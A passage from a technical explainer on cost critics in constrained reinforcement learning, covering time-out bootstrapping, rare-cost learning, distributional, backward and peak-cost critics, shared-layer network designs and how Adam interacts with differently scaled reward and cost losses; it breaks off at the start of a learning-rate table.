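After a real termination, OmniSafe's code sets the value of the final state to zero for both critics. After a time-out, or when the batch ends mid-episode, it uses each critic's own prediction instead, so even the Monte Carlo targets then contain a prediction of what comes after the last step. Stable-Baselines3, a general reinforcement learning library, also bootstraps at time-outs (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*).

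Using zero at a time-out would make the targets inconsistent. With a steady cost of 0.025 per step, the target would be 2.5 early in the episode but only 0.24 with ten steps left, even though the robot might be in the same position. A critic that is not given the time would have to average these cases, and would predict values about 10% too low over a 1,000-step episode.

One alternative is to include the time step in the critic's input. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) adds the normalised time step to the state in its experiments, where episodes also stop at 1,000 steps. Zero is then a valid final value, because the critic can learn that little cost remains near the end. Including the time step is also the natural choice for predicting the undiscounted cost left in the episode. With γ = 1 and bootstrapping at every time-out, a steady cost would make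 the targets grow without bound.

Early termination creates a different problem for the cost critic. Suppose a robot in a dangerous area has a predicted future cost of 3.0, then crashes at a cost of 1, and the crash ends the episode. The TD error is 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 3.0 = −2.0, so the crash counts as a reduction in cost. The calculation is correct, since a robot that has stopped incurs no more costs, but the designer wanted to discourage crashes. Lost future reward may still do so. If it doesn't, the cost function needs an extra penalty for ending early.

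### Why rare costs are hard to learn

At the limit of 25, a batch of 20,000 steps contains about 500 unsafe steps. These are not independent, because a robot that enters a hazard usually stays there for several steps. If a visit lasts ten steps, the batch contains only about 50 visits.

The Monte Carlo targets are therefore noisy. If visits start at random times, the discounted future cost has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.4, so a single target's typical error is larger than the value the critic should learn. Bootstrapping reduces this noise but relies on a critic trained on the same few visits.

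Rarer events are much harder for a cost critic to learn. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of one collision per episode. A batch of 20 episodes then contains two collisions on average, and 12% of batches contain none. Only the 100 or so steps before each collision have Monte Carlo targets well above zero, and these make up about 1% of the batch. A critic that predicts zero everywhere has a mean squared error of only about 0.005, so the loss can be very low even though the critic has learned nothing about collisions.

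On-policy training makes this even harder because it discards each batch after use. A batch without collisions pushes the cost predictions towards zero, and no earlier examples remain to push them back up. As the policy becomes safer, the cost critic also gets fewer examples of danger. Model-free methods that store no old data must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, which Ray and colleagues see as a fundamental limitation.

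Larger batches help. Ray and colleagues use batches of 30,000 steps for the simpler robots and 60,000 for the four-legged Doggo. A cost that rises as the robot approaches a hazard would also give the critic more to learn from, but it would change what the limit means. The original CPO experiments shaped the cost with a learned failure predictor. Ray and colleagues left the predictor out of their version of CPO, which exceeded the limit in almost every environment, though they attribute this to approximation errors in general.

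### Distributional critics for tail risk

An expected total does not measure how bad the worst episodes are. If 90 of a policy's 100 episodes cost 10 each and the other ten cost 160 each, the average is 25. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 0.1 it is 160 here, so a CVaR limit of 25 would rule this policy out.

An ordinary cost critic cannot supply this number. A distributional critic can, because it learns the probability distribution of future cost instead of its mean. Write Z_C(s) for the random discounted cost from state s. Its target is again one step of cost plus a discounted prediction, but now for the whole distribution:

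Z_C(sₜ) has the same distribution as cₜ + γZ_C(sₜ₊₁)

The simplest version assumes a normal distribution and trains one output for the mean V_C and another for the variance. The variance follows from the mean of the squared future cost, M_C, which has its own one-step target:

yₜ = cₜ² + 2γcₜV_C(sₜ₊₁) + γ²M_C(sₜ₊₁)

Subtracting V_C² from M_C gives the variance, so the critic now also predicts the spread that was only noise for the ordinary critic. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation σ. For a normal distribution, CVaR at α = 0.1 is V_C + 1.75σ, which is about 8.5 with the mean of 2.5 and standard deviation of 3.4 from the hazard visits above.

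Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an off-policy algorithm, introduced this normal approximation for safety constraints. The approximation fits rare costs poorly. It cannot represent a long tail of very bad outcomes, and in the example it assigns a 23% probability to negative future costs, which are impossible. Critics that predict a set of quantiles, such as the 5th, 15th and 25th percentiles, do not assume a normal distribution. They minimise a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally, and averaging the highest quantiles gives the CVaR. Safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) extends the λ-weighted mixture of short and long targets from single numbers to whole distributions, which makes the critic less dependent on its own early predictions.

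Tail estimates need even more data than averages. The worst 10% of a 20-episode batch is two episodes, so each on-policy batch provides little direct evidence about the tail cost that training is supposed to limit. The discounting mismatch also remains, because the CVaR of discounted future cost is not the CVaR of the episode's total cost.

### Backward value functions for cost already incurred

A normal cost critic looks forward, but how much cost the robot can still afford depends on what it has already incurred. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, train a second cost critic that looks backwards. It predicts the cost that the policy has typically incurred by the time it reaches a state:

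V_B(s) = E[ cₜ + cₜ₋₁ + … + c₀ | sₜ = s ]

The backward critic V_B has the one-step target yₜ = cₜ + V_B(sₜ₋₁), with a value of zero before the first step. It can be trained on ordinary episodes, because the program only has to read them in reverse.

Adding the two predictions gives an estimate of the whole episode's cost from any state along the way. The algorithm requires this estimate to stay within the limit in every state:

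V_B(s) + V_C(s) − c(s) ≤ d

Subtracting the current cost avoids counting it twice, since both predictions include it. For robots with continuous actions, a safety layer replaces the forward value with Q_C(s, a), approximates the constraint as linear in the action, and shifts the policy's mean action by the smallest amount that satisfies the linearized constraint. This correction has a closed-form solution, so the method doesn't need a multiplier that is updated slowly over many batches.

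The program can add up the cost incurred so far, as Sauté RL and SMPO do. V_B instead predicts the average of this cost over all the ways of reaching a state. If half the episodes arrive there with a cost of 0 and half with a cost of 40, it predicts 20 for all of them. This lets the policy depend only on the ordinary state, but the constraint still holds only on average, and the policy is no more cautious in an episode that has already incurred a high cost.

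Satija and colleagues prove that a feasible policy stays feasible if each update is small enough. The condition is very strict for long episodes. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and 10 units of slack, the action probabilities in any state may change by at most 0.000005 in total variation. The theory also assumes undiscounted values and a stationary distribution of states, while the experiments use γ = 0.99 and start from a random policy. Discounting gives older costs less weight in the backward critic's prediction. Halfway through a 1,000-step episode with a steady cost of 0.025 per step, the forward and backward predictions would add up to about 5, while the episode's total cost is 25.

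The first test was a 12 × 12 grid with randomly placed pits, where each pit had a cost of 10 and the cost limit was 20. Over 20 seeds, the method kept to the limit better than a Lyapunov-based method, which derives its own constraint for every state, but earned somewhat less reward. The second set of tests used three simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. The method stayed within the limit for most of training and again kept to it better than the Lyapunov-based method, especially with A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm than PPO.

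The exception was PPO on Point-Circle, a task in which a robot earns reward for circling but must stay inside a narrower safe region. Some runs found a good, safe policy, but others got stuck in unsafe states and never recovered, even though the algorithm has a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost. Satija and colleagues report these results as training curves and do not compare against PPO-Lagrangian.

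### Peak-cost critics

For some systems, the total matters less than the single worst moment. A motor may survive many small overloads but not one large one. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train the cost critic to predict the highest cost still to come. Leaving out an extra term that guards against errors in the simulator, its target is:

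yₜ = (1 − γ)cₜ + γ max(cₜ, V_peak(sₜ₊₁))

At γ = 1, this target is the larger of the current cost and the predicted future peak. With the 0-or-1 costs of the Goal task, V_peak would then be the probability of at least one more unsafe step. The target is more informative when costs vary in size.

Discounting also weakens distant peaks. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 10 that is 161 steps ahead contributes slightly less than 2 to the prediction. The formal constraint applies only to the initial states, where such a peak could stay within a limit of 2. The algorithm is stricter and checks the highest prediction over all states in the batch.

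GAE requires a return that is a sum over time steps, and the peak cost is a maximum, so the algorithm uses GAE for the reward but only a one-step advantage for the peak cost. Errors in the critic therefore carry over fully into the cost advantage. The algorithm also replaces the exact maximum with a smooth approximation that is never below it, which makes the cost predictions slightly conservative.

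The change of target also affects the Lagrangian. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues construct an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 4 at no cost and ends the episode. The other gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and lets the agent choose again. The limit on the expected peak is 0.4, and γ = 0.9. The best feasible policy that uses the same probabilities at every step ends the episode with probability 0.2 each time, for a return of 25.7. No multiplier leads to this policy. For any fixed λ, the best choice is either to continue forever, which breaks the limit, or to stop immediately, which returns 4. The Lagrangian's bound on the return is 64.8, and the difference from 25.7 is called a duality gap. (The published derivation has a sign error that makes the multiplier −152 instead of 152, but the gap is the same.)

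The gap arises because the agent has to randomise at every step. If it instead decided once per episode, continuing forever with probability 0.8 and stopping immediately otherwise, its expected peak would be exactly 0.4 and its return would be 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8. That would close the gap, but a standard policy network doesn't store such a decision between steps.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the Lagrangian with an algorithm that switches between improving reward and improving safety. In each iteration, it chooses between them by comparing the average value from the reward critic, divided by a constant β, with the largest predicted violation. It then trains only the corresponding critic. The other critic is not updated while the policy changes, so its predictions may be out of date when the algorithm switches. The theory guarantees a violation of at most 1/(β(1 − γ)) for rewards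 scaled to a range of 1. One experiment uses β = 25 and a limit of 2. With γ = 0.99, the bound would be 4, twice that limit.

That experiment used CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. When the cart was outside the safe zone, the cost equalled its distance from the centre. Ending the episode before step 450 added a cost of 10, which removes the incentive to fail early. The switching method stayed under the limit and earned more reward than a Lagrangian method. After training with small random changes in gravity, it also had a peak cost of zero under larger changes, while the Lagrangian method exceeded the limit.

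On HalfCheetah, the limit applied to how far the largest joint torque exceeded 0.5. All the methods, including a Lagrangian method with a cumulative-cost critic, were safe during training. When gravity varied at test time, the version trained with varying gravity stayed under the limit and had the highest return. Its training conditions also differed, so this result cannot be credited to the peak-cost critic alone.

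## Network designs: separate networks, shared layers and multiple heads

A single network can predict both reward and cost, or each can have its own network. The policy can also share layers with the critics. These choices determine which weights each loss changes, and so whether a poor fit to the cost can disturb the reward predictions or even the policy's behaviour.

### Four designs

Suppose every network for a robot like Point, with 60 inputs and two motor commands, has two hidden layers of 64 units. The hidden layers have 60 × 64 + 64 = 3,904 and 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 weights and biases. A single output adds 65, so one critic has 8,129 parameters. The policy has 8,196 because it outputs an average for each command and stores how much each command varies.

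In a fully separate design, the policy loss trains only the policy, L_R trains only the reward critic and L_C trains only the cost critic, so no gradient passes from one network to another. The networks still influence each other, because the policy loss uses advantages computed from the critics' predictions, and the policy determines which states the critics learn from.

The two critics can instead share a trunk, meaning early layers that serve several outputs. Each output then has only its own final layer, or head. If h(s) stands for the 64 features that the trunk computes, the predictions are:

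V_R(s) = w_R · h(s) + b_R

V_C(s) = w_C · h(s) + b_C

The reward and cost losses each train their own head, and the sum of their gradients updates the shared layers. If one loss is much larger, it mostly determines what the shared features represent. As with separate networks, though, changing the Lagrange multiplier λ does not require retraining the critics.

With several constraints, a single cost network can have one head per constraint, while the reward critic remains a separate network. The losses from all the cost heads then train the cost network's shared layers without updating the reward critic.

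The policy and all the critics can also share one trunk, but then every critic update also changes the action probabilities. This weakens the limits that TRPO and PPO place on policy changes, because a policy update can stay within its KL limit and a later critic refit can push the policy past it. The order of the two updates therefore matters, though it hardly does with separate networks.

| Design | Parameters, one cost | Parameters, ten costs |
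|---|---|---|
| Separate policy, reward critic and cost critics | 24,454 | 97,615 |
| Separate policy and reward critic, one cost network with a head per constraint | 24,454 | 25,039 |
| Separate policy, all critics on one trunk | 16,390 | 16,975 |
| Policy and all critics on one trunk | 8,326 | 8,911 |

With one cost, sharing layers saves at most about 16,000 parameters, and the computation this avoids is trivial compared with simulating a robot. The saving becomes noticeable when there are many constraints or when the network is a language model with billions of parameters.

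A program can also block a head's gradient at the trunk, so that the head uses the trunk's features without training them. If only the reward loss trained the trunk, the cost head would be a linear fit to 64 features that it cannot influence. This would probably work badly in the Goal task, where the reward depends on the goal's location and the cost depends on the hazards' locations, because the reward loss does little to make the trunk represent hazards.

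### Default sizes

OmniSafe and the related library SafePO use separate networks for the policy, reward critic and cost critic, each with two tanh layers of 64 units by default. For Doggo and Ant, two four-legged robots that are harder to control, SafePO raises the width to 256. With 60 inputs, a critic of that width has 81,665 parameters, about ten times as many as the default. SafePO's documentation describes its PPO and TRPO settings as basically those in common use, so the sizes come from unconstrained reinforcement learning rather than from tuning a cost critic.

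In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) infer an unknown constraint from an expert's behaviour, then use PPO and a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy to respect it. The policy, reward critic and cost critic each have two tanh layers of 64 units in all five environments, including Ant. Although the paper attributes the policy training step to Tessler and colleagues, whose RCPO has a single penalised critic, the paper's settings list a separate cost value network.

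The inferred cost function is much smaller than the cost critic, with one hidden layer of 20 units for HalfCheetah and two of 40 units each for Ant. The smaller size makes sense because the cost function only evaluates the current state and action, while the critic must also account for the states the policy will visit next.

None of these works varies the width of the cost critic while keeping the reward critic fixed, and it is not obvious which should be larger. In the running example, each batch contains only about 50 visits to hazards. A network with 8,129 parameters can probably memorise much of the noise in those visits, which would make its predictions on the next batch worse, and a wider network could do so more easily. This favours a small cost critic, or fewer passes over each batch. But the cost critic may need to be larger because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard,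 while progress towards the goal changes smoothly, and sharp edges usually take more units to fit.

Holding back a few episodes from each refit would help to show whether the critic for a given task is too small or is memorising its training data. A critic that is too small has a high error on both the training and held-out episodes, while one that memorises has a low error only on the training episodes.

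### One network for ten costs

The best experiment on cost critic design comes from walking robots. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained controllers for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas in simulation, then ran two of them on real robots outdoors. They wanted to spend less time tuning rewards. Earlier controllers of this kind had between 6 and 14 reward terms, each with its own weight. Kim and colleagues used three, for following the speed command, keeping torque low and moving smoothly, and expressed the other requirements as eleven constraints. Six of these limit how often something undesirable happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the robot's body touching the ground. The other five limit an average, such as how fast a foot slides while touching the ground.

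The algorithm is a version of interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which has no Lagrange multiplier. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective for each constraint k:

log(dₖ − J_Cₖ) / t

Here dₖ is the limit, J_Cₖ the expected cost and t a constant, set to 100 in the experiments. The barrier falls steeply as the cost approaches its limit. Its gradient is the gradient of −J_Cₖ multiplied by a weight, 1/(t(dₖ − J_Cₖ)). At t = 100, the weight is 0.1 when the slack, dₖ − J_Cₖ, is 0.1, and 1 when the slack is 0.01. Because the weights differ between constraints and change with every update, the algorithm needs a separate advantage for each cost. A new policy usually breaks some of the limits, which would make the logarithm undefined, so the algorithm temporarily raises those limits to slightly above the current cost.

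Kim and colleagues compare three ways to build the cost critics for ten constraints. (The eleventh constraint, on symmetric movement, needs no critic because it can be calculated directly from the policy's outputs.) The multi-head design is one network with ten outputs. The separate design has ten networks, each as large as the multi-head one. The reduced design also has ten networks, but they are smaller, so that together they have as many parameters as the multi-head network.

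| Cost critic design | Parameters | Prediction loss | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ten heads | 0.1 million | 0.468 ± 0.120 | 0.23 s |
| Ten separate networks | 1 million | 0.435 ± 0.139 | 0.56 s |
| Ten separate networks, reduced | 0.1 million | 0.534 ± 0.205 | 0.33 s |

The ten full-sized networks predict best, with a loss 7% lower than the multi-head network's. At equal size, the multi-head network predicts better than the reduced networks, whose loss is 14% higher and varies more. Sharing layers therefore seems to use a limited number of parameters well. The evidence is weak, though, because the spreads are several times larger than the differences between the averages.

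Kim and colleagues compare the two designs' final rewards only as curves, and they describe the multi-head version's reward as similar to that of the ten full-sized networks. The only final reward they give as a number is −0.242, for the multi-head version in a comparison with another algorithm. All three reward terms are penalties, so the best possible reward is zero. If the rewards are similar, a 7% difference in prediction loss had little effect on the policy.

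The multi-head network saves a modest amount of time. The paper also gives the cost critics' time as a percentage of the time taken by everything else, such as simulation, which implies that everything else takes 2.25 seconds per iteration. A full iteration then takes about 2.5 seconds with the multi-head network and 2.8 with ten separate ones. At that rate, the 24 hours of simulated training with the multi-head network would become about 27 with separate networks. The gap would grow with more constraints and disappear with only one, because a multi-head cost network with a single head is an ordinary cost critic.

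Comparing the two designs with separate networks also comes closest to testing the effect of cost critic size. Cutting each network to about 10,000 parameters, not far above the 8,129 in the worked example, raised the prediction loss by 23%. The default width may therefore be too small for a robot like this one, which also receives information about the terrain around each foot.

A single loss for ten costs can hide a bad prediction for one of them. On Raibo, the robot in most of these experiments, the trained policy's average cost was 0.32 for unwanted body movement and 0.002 for body contact, so a head that always predicted zero body contact would add little to the total loss. The paper lists final costs only for the multi-head version, which met all its limits, so it is unclear whether the choice of critic affected safety.

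The experiment does not test sharing layers between the reward and cost critics, because the reward critic is a separate network in all three versions. Its result may not carry over to that case. The ten cost heads can probably use many of the same features, because joint angles, foot speed and body contact all depend on the same few facts about how the robot is moving. Reward and cost have less in common in a task like Goal.

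### Shared layers for reward and cost

The critic that Bohez and colleagues train for the Minitaur robot has shared layers and separate heads for speed, power use, leg collisions and the state-dependent multiplier. Its hidden layers have 300 and 200 units, and the model has a memory layer of 100 cells because the sensors do not measure the robot's full state. Memory is a good reason to share layers, because every head depends on the same estimate of the robot's state and separate critics would each have to learn it. In three of the paper's four settings, the critic is wider than the policy. For the real robot arm, the critic's layers have 400 and 200 units and the policy's have 200 each.

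The total loss adds up the squared errors of the value heads and a loss for the multiplier:

L_λ = average of λ(s) × (Q_R(s, a) − V_min)

V_min is the required value, since this method constrains the reward. If the predicted value is too low, the bracket is negative and training lowers the loss by raising λ(s). The program blocks the gradient through Q_R, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing its value prediction directly. But the shared layers still receive a gradient through λ(s). Unlike a squared error, this loss does not level off while the robot falls short of the required value, so it keeps changing the features that the value heads use. Bohez and colleagues multiply this loss by a constant to balance it against the value losses. The constant is 1 for the simpler simulated tasks, 0.001 for Minitaur and 0.0001 for the robot arm. They do not compare the shared critic with separate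 ones.

A recent design shares even more. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to reconnect parts of a power grid to keep it running. The cost is a weighted sum of the share of grid nodes with a voltage outside the permitted range and the share of overloaded lines. An encoder, or trunk, turns the state of the grid into 128 features, which the policy, the reward critic and the cost critic all use. Only the critics train the encoder, with the loss L_R + λ_c L_C, while the policy's loss changes only the policy's own layers. This avoids one problem with a single trunk, because the policy's gradient cannot damage the critics' features, but critic updates still change the policy's input.

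The multiplier λ_c has the unusual role here of emphasizing cost prediction in the encoder's training when the predicted cost is above a threshold. A fixed coefficient weighs cost against reward in the policy's objective. λ_c never decreases, since each update adds a step size times the excess over the threshold, or zero if there is no excess.

In the published settings, the cost threshold is 1, but the cost critic ends in a sigmoid function, which keeps its output below 1. The output therefore never exceeds the threshold, so the policy's cost penalty is always zero and λ_c stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the cost critic is never trained. Unless the code differs from the paper, the cost critic can influence the policy only through its effect on the shared encoder.

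Zhang and colleagues replace the ordinary algorithm in ACE, an earlier system in which a language model suggests actions, with their own safe one. On a grid with 118 nodes, the share of time with overloads fell from 0.85% to 0.49%, the share with voltage violations fell from 6.8% to 3.1%, and the grid survived for 271 steps instead of 190. On a 36-node grid, it also survived longer, but overloads rose from 1.38% to 1.50% and voltage violations from 2.5% to 3.7%. If the penalty was inactive, these differences come either from the effect of cost prediction on the encoder or from chance. The tables give no spread between runs, so it is hard to tell which. The paper's ablations vary only how the language model intervenes, so they don't isolate the encoder's effect.

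Both systems are off-policy, so they can keep training on stored examples of rare costs, which an on-policy cost head cannot do. Sharing a trunk with the reward head might help an on-policy cost head, because the reward loss would keep training the trunk on batches without any costs. But those updates might just as easily erase the features that the cost head depends on. Neither paper provides experimental evidence for either effect.

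### Sharing layers with the policy

The evidence on sharing layers between policy and critic is better, but it comes from problems without constraints. In *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, varying over 50 design choices. Separate policy and value networks did better than shared ones on four of the five robots. This is the main empirical reason to keep the networks separate in tasks like Goal, where the inputs are a short list of numbers and each network can easily learn its own features.

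Learning from images is different because the early layers have to extract objects and positions from pixels, and both the policy and the critic need the result. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, also from 2020. They argued that with a single trunk, the two losses can interfere, and the policy and critic have to train on the data equally often, though a critic can usually benefit from more passes. Their algorithm therefore trains separate networks most of the time. After every 32 rounds of policy updates, it runs a phase in which the policy network also learns to predict values through an additional head. This gives the policy's trunk features from value prediction, while a KL penalty keeps the action probabilities close to what they were before the phase. On 16 video games, the method needed less data to learn than PPO.

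A constrained version could add one extra head for reward and another for cost. The KL penalty would be especially useful here, since a policy just inside its cost limit has little room for accidental changes. In constrained training, a single trunk would also bring back some of the problems that separate critics avoid. The policy loss changes with λ, so a rise in λ would change the gradients passing through the trunk and could disturb both critics, even though their targets have not changed.

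### Wider critics, normalisation and loss of plasticity

Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that the policy and critic need different widths. A policy that was too narrow or too wide could do much worse, but a wider critic had no apparent downside. On HalfCheetah, the best results came from 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy and 256 in the critic. Safe RL libraries use the same width for the policy, reward critic and cost critic, so their critics may be too small. This may not apply to cost critics, because a rare cost gives the critic a useful signal at far fewer steps than an ordinary reward does.

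Wider networks often need normalisation to train well. SafePO's developers consistently got better results when they normalised the observations, which means subtracting each input's running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. They found no consistent benefit from normalising the reward.

Layer normalisation does something similar inside the network, by rescaling a layer's values for each state to have mean 0 and variance 1. In a tanh network, this can keep units from saturating. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but about 0.01 at an input of 3, so a unit with large inputs passes back almost no gradient and practically stops learning. SimBa, a 2025 design by Lee and colleagues, combines observation normalisation, layer normalisation and shortcut connections around blocks of layers. With this design, several algorithms, including PPO, benefited from larger networks.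 But most of the evidence for large, normalised critics comes from off-policy learning, where a critic trains on stored data for much longer.

Saturated units are one cause of loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at fitting new targets. Juliani and Ash studied this problem in on-policy learning in 2024 and found that it was widespread when the environment changed during training. Several remedies from other settings failed or made things worse, but methods that continually refresh the network's weights worked more reliably. In the same year, Moalla and colleagues showed in *No Representation, No Trust* that PPO's features can deteriorate until the policy collapses, regardless of how well the critic is doing. A loss term that limited how fast the features changed reduced the problem.

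None of these studies includes a cost critic, though there are reasons to expect one to be vulnerable. Its targets keep changing as the policy becomes safer. If the cost comes from rare collisions, the critic may fit targets near zero for dozens of batches and then suddenly have to learn to predict the cost of a new kind of accident.

Checking for lost plasticity takes little compute. Late in training, a program can train the current cost critic and a newly initialised one on the same batch for the same large number of steps. If the new critic has a lower error on held-out episodes, the old one has lost plasticity. Replacing a critic is easier than replacing a policy because the new critic can train on the current batch before the next one arrives. The replacement does not immediately change the robot's behaviour, but the first few sets of cost advantages may be less accurate than before.

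## Optimisers, learning rates and the scale of the two losses

The designer chooses the units of the rewards and costs, so their scales can differ widely. In the grid world of Satija and colleagues, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000 and each pit incurs a cost of 10. Critics that predict larger numbers tend to make larger errors, and the loss squares those errors, so one critic's loss can be thousands of times the other's. Whether this affects training depends on the optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the weights, and on whether the critics share layers.

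### How Adam responds to the size of a loss

In plain gradient descent, each step is the gradient times the learning rate, so a loss that is 100 times larger produces steps that are 100 times larger. Adam, the usual optimiser for critics, removes most of this effect. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define it, the program keeps two running averages for every weight θ, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With n counting the optimiser's steps, the update is:

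mₙ = β₁mₙ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₙ

vₙ = β₂vₙ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₙ²

m̂ₙ = mₙ/(1 − β₁ⁿ), v̂ₙ = vₙ/(1 − β₂ⁿ)

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ − α m̂ₙ/(√v̂ₙ + ε)

The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero. With the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 gradients and v roughly the last 1,000. The learning rate is α, and ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁸) that prevents division by zero.

Multiplying the loss by a positive constant c multiplies every gradient by c, so m̂ and √v̂ are also multiplied by c. The two factors cancel, and the step stays the same apart from the negligible effect of ε. A weight that only the cost loss affects therefore moves in almost the same way whether the coefficient on that loss is 0.25 or 25.

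FSRL adds the policy loss to 0.25 times the sum of the critic losses and gives the total to one optimiser, while OmniSafe creates a separate Adam optimiser for the cost critic. Adam normalises each weight's gradient separately, so these two common designs produce the same critic steps if the networks are separate and the learning rates are equal. FSRL's coefficient of 0.25 then has practically no effect, unless the program also clips the combined gradient.

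With Adam, steady gradients give steps of about the learning rate α. Noisy gradients give smaller steps because they partly cancel in m, the running average of the gradient, but not in v, the running average of its square. Rare costs can give larger steps. Kingma and Ba show that if a gradient was zero at every earlier step, the first non-zero one moves the weight by up to α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), where β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of m and v. With the default values, this is 3.2α.

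The cancellation also assumes that c stays the same throughout training. Suppose a weight in the cost critic usually has a gradient of 4, and a collision produces a single gradient of 400. The immediate step is 3.3α. The collision's effect on m soon fades, but v stays large for much longer, so ordinary gradients of 4 then produce steps of only about 0.3α. These steps are still below 0.5α after 1,000 updates, so the critic learns slowly for some time after the collision.

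### Shared layers add the gradients first

In a shared trunk, the reward and cost gradients are already added together when Adam rescales them. For the trunk features h, the gradient of the two squared errors is:

2(V_R − yᴿ)w_R + 2(V_C − yꟲ)w_C

If the two heads have weights of similar size, an error of 100 contributes a hundred times as much to the gradient of the shared layers as an error of 1. The squared-error losses differ by a factor of 10,000. Adam rescales the summed gradient to a normal step size, but about 99% of that step still comes from the larger error. A coefficient of 1/100 on the larger loss would balance the two gradients.

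The imbalance between the two losses depends on the prediction errors, so it shrinks as the head with the large target learns, until that head's only remaining error comes from noise in its targets. In the Goal task, the unconstrained policy has a V_R of about 2.6 and a V_C of about 4.8, so neither loss should dominate by much. In the grid world, a shared trunk would at first learn mostly to predict reward.

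Research on networks trained on several image-processing tasks supports this concern about scale. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) compared gradients between tasks and between images within one task. Gradient directions conflicted as much between images as between tasks, and sometimes more. Tasks differed mainly in the size of their gradients.

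Elich and colleagues also compared Adam with gradient descent. On a small artificial problem with two losses, plain gradient descent on their sum did not reach the minimum from all three starting points within 100,000 steps at any learning rate tested. Adam did so in at most 709 steps at a rate of 0.1, but failed at 0.001. On two sets of street and indoor images, with two network designs each, 42 Adam runs were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other run beat them on one measure without losing on another, compared with 7 runs of gradient descent with momentum. Adam therefore works fairly well with unequal losses, but only at a suitable learning rate.

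### Four ways to arrange the optimisers

*Optimizer Architecture in Stable-Baselines3 for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an unreviewed blog post, compares four arrangements for critics with a shared trunk. Its web address contains the year 2020, but it cites papers from 2024, so it must be more recent.

The simplest arrangement is to train both critics with one optimiser on a weighted sum of their losses. The larger error then dominates the gradient updates to the shared trunk unless the weights correct for it.

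A program can instead give each critic its own optimiser and assign the trunk to one of the optimisers. If the reward optimiser updates the trunk using only the reward loss, the effect is the same as blocking the cost head's gradient at the trunk.

Another option is to let both optimisers update the trunk. Adam then rescales each loss's gradient separately before the steps are added, so a hundredfold difference in scale between the losses no longer affects the update. Elich and colleagues derive the same result for shared layers with one Adam optimiser per task. According to the blog post, updating the trunk twice can make training unstable. This is partly because two steps of size α can add up to 2α, which halving the trunk's learning rate would offset. The program also has to compute the two gradients separately and store two sets of running averages for the trunk.

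*Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) uses separate optimisers and controls each task's influence through its learning rate, because scaling the gradients would have no effect. It also notes that when training alternates between tasks under a single Adam optimiser, the running average m mixes the gradients of all the tasks, so a step meant for one task also moves the weights in the direction of the others.

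The last arrangement is one optimiser with a separate learning rate for each group of parameters. This changes how fast each head learns, but the trunk still receives the summed gradient, so the imbalance remains there.

The blog post first tests all four on a toy problem in which one head has to predict 1 and the other 100. Letting both optimisers update the trunk converged fastest. A single optimiser with a higher learning rate for the second head and a lower one for the first reached a better solution later in training. This problem needs no shared features, since each head could learn a constant. The training curves therefore show how quickly a head can reach its target, but provide little evidence about whether one critic damages features that the other needs.

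The second test trains the Point robot and a car on the level 1 Goal task for 5 million steps, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. It uses one optimiser throughout. One version sets every learning rate to 0.0003, and the other raises only the cost critic's rate, to 0.001. The post reports a large improvement with the higher rate, but gives only curves of reward and cost. It does not test separate optimisers on the robots. It also does not raise the reward critic's rate, so the benefit might be specific to costs, or 0.0003 might be too low for both critics.

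### Why a larger target may need a higher rate

Adam limits each weight's step to about the learning rate α, however large the error is. A critic with larger target values therefore takes more steps to reach them, and lowering its learning rate would slow it further. A lower rate would be right for plain gradient descent, where large errors already produce large steps.

Take a critic whose last hidden layer has 64 tanh units, all saturated at −1 or 1. At a rate of 0.0003, each of the 64 output weights and the bias can change by about 0.0003 per step. If every change helps, the prediction moves by:

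64 × 0.0003 + 0.0003 = 0.0195

Starting from zero, the critic's prediction takes about 50 steps to reach 1 and about 5,000 to reach 100. At a rate of 0.001, these fall to about 15 and 1,500 steps. When the units are not saturated, the output layer moves the prediction less, but changes in earlier layers also move it.

A higher learning rate makes the prediction settle less precisely, because each noisy step can still move it by up to 0.065 instead of 0.0195 once it is close to its target.

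This argument does not fully explain the robot results. Reaching a V_C of 4.8 takes only about 250 steps at the lower rate, fewer than the 313 steps the optimiser takes in a single pass over a batch of 20,000 environment steps with minibatches of 64. But the 250-step estimate assumes that every gradient points the same way, and cost gradients are noisy. If noise reduced the average step to a tenth of α, the critic would need about 2,500 steps, and the policy might have changed by then. In that case, a higher rate would help even though the target is small.

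Satija and colleagues tuned the two learning rates separately, choosing from nine values between 0.00001 and 0.1. In their grid world, they settled on 0.001 for the reward estimators and 0.0005 for the cost estimators. This is the reverse of the blog post's choice, but it fits the same argument because the reward targets in the grid world were much larger.

These are the learning rates that the libraries and papers give:

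| Source | Policy | Reward critic | Cost critic |
|---|---|---|---|
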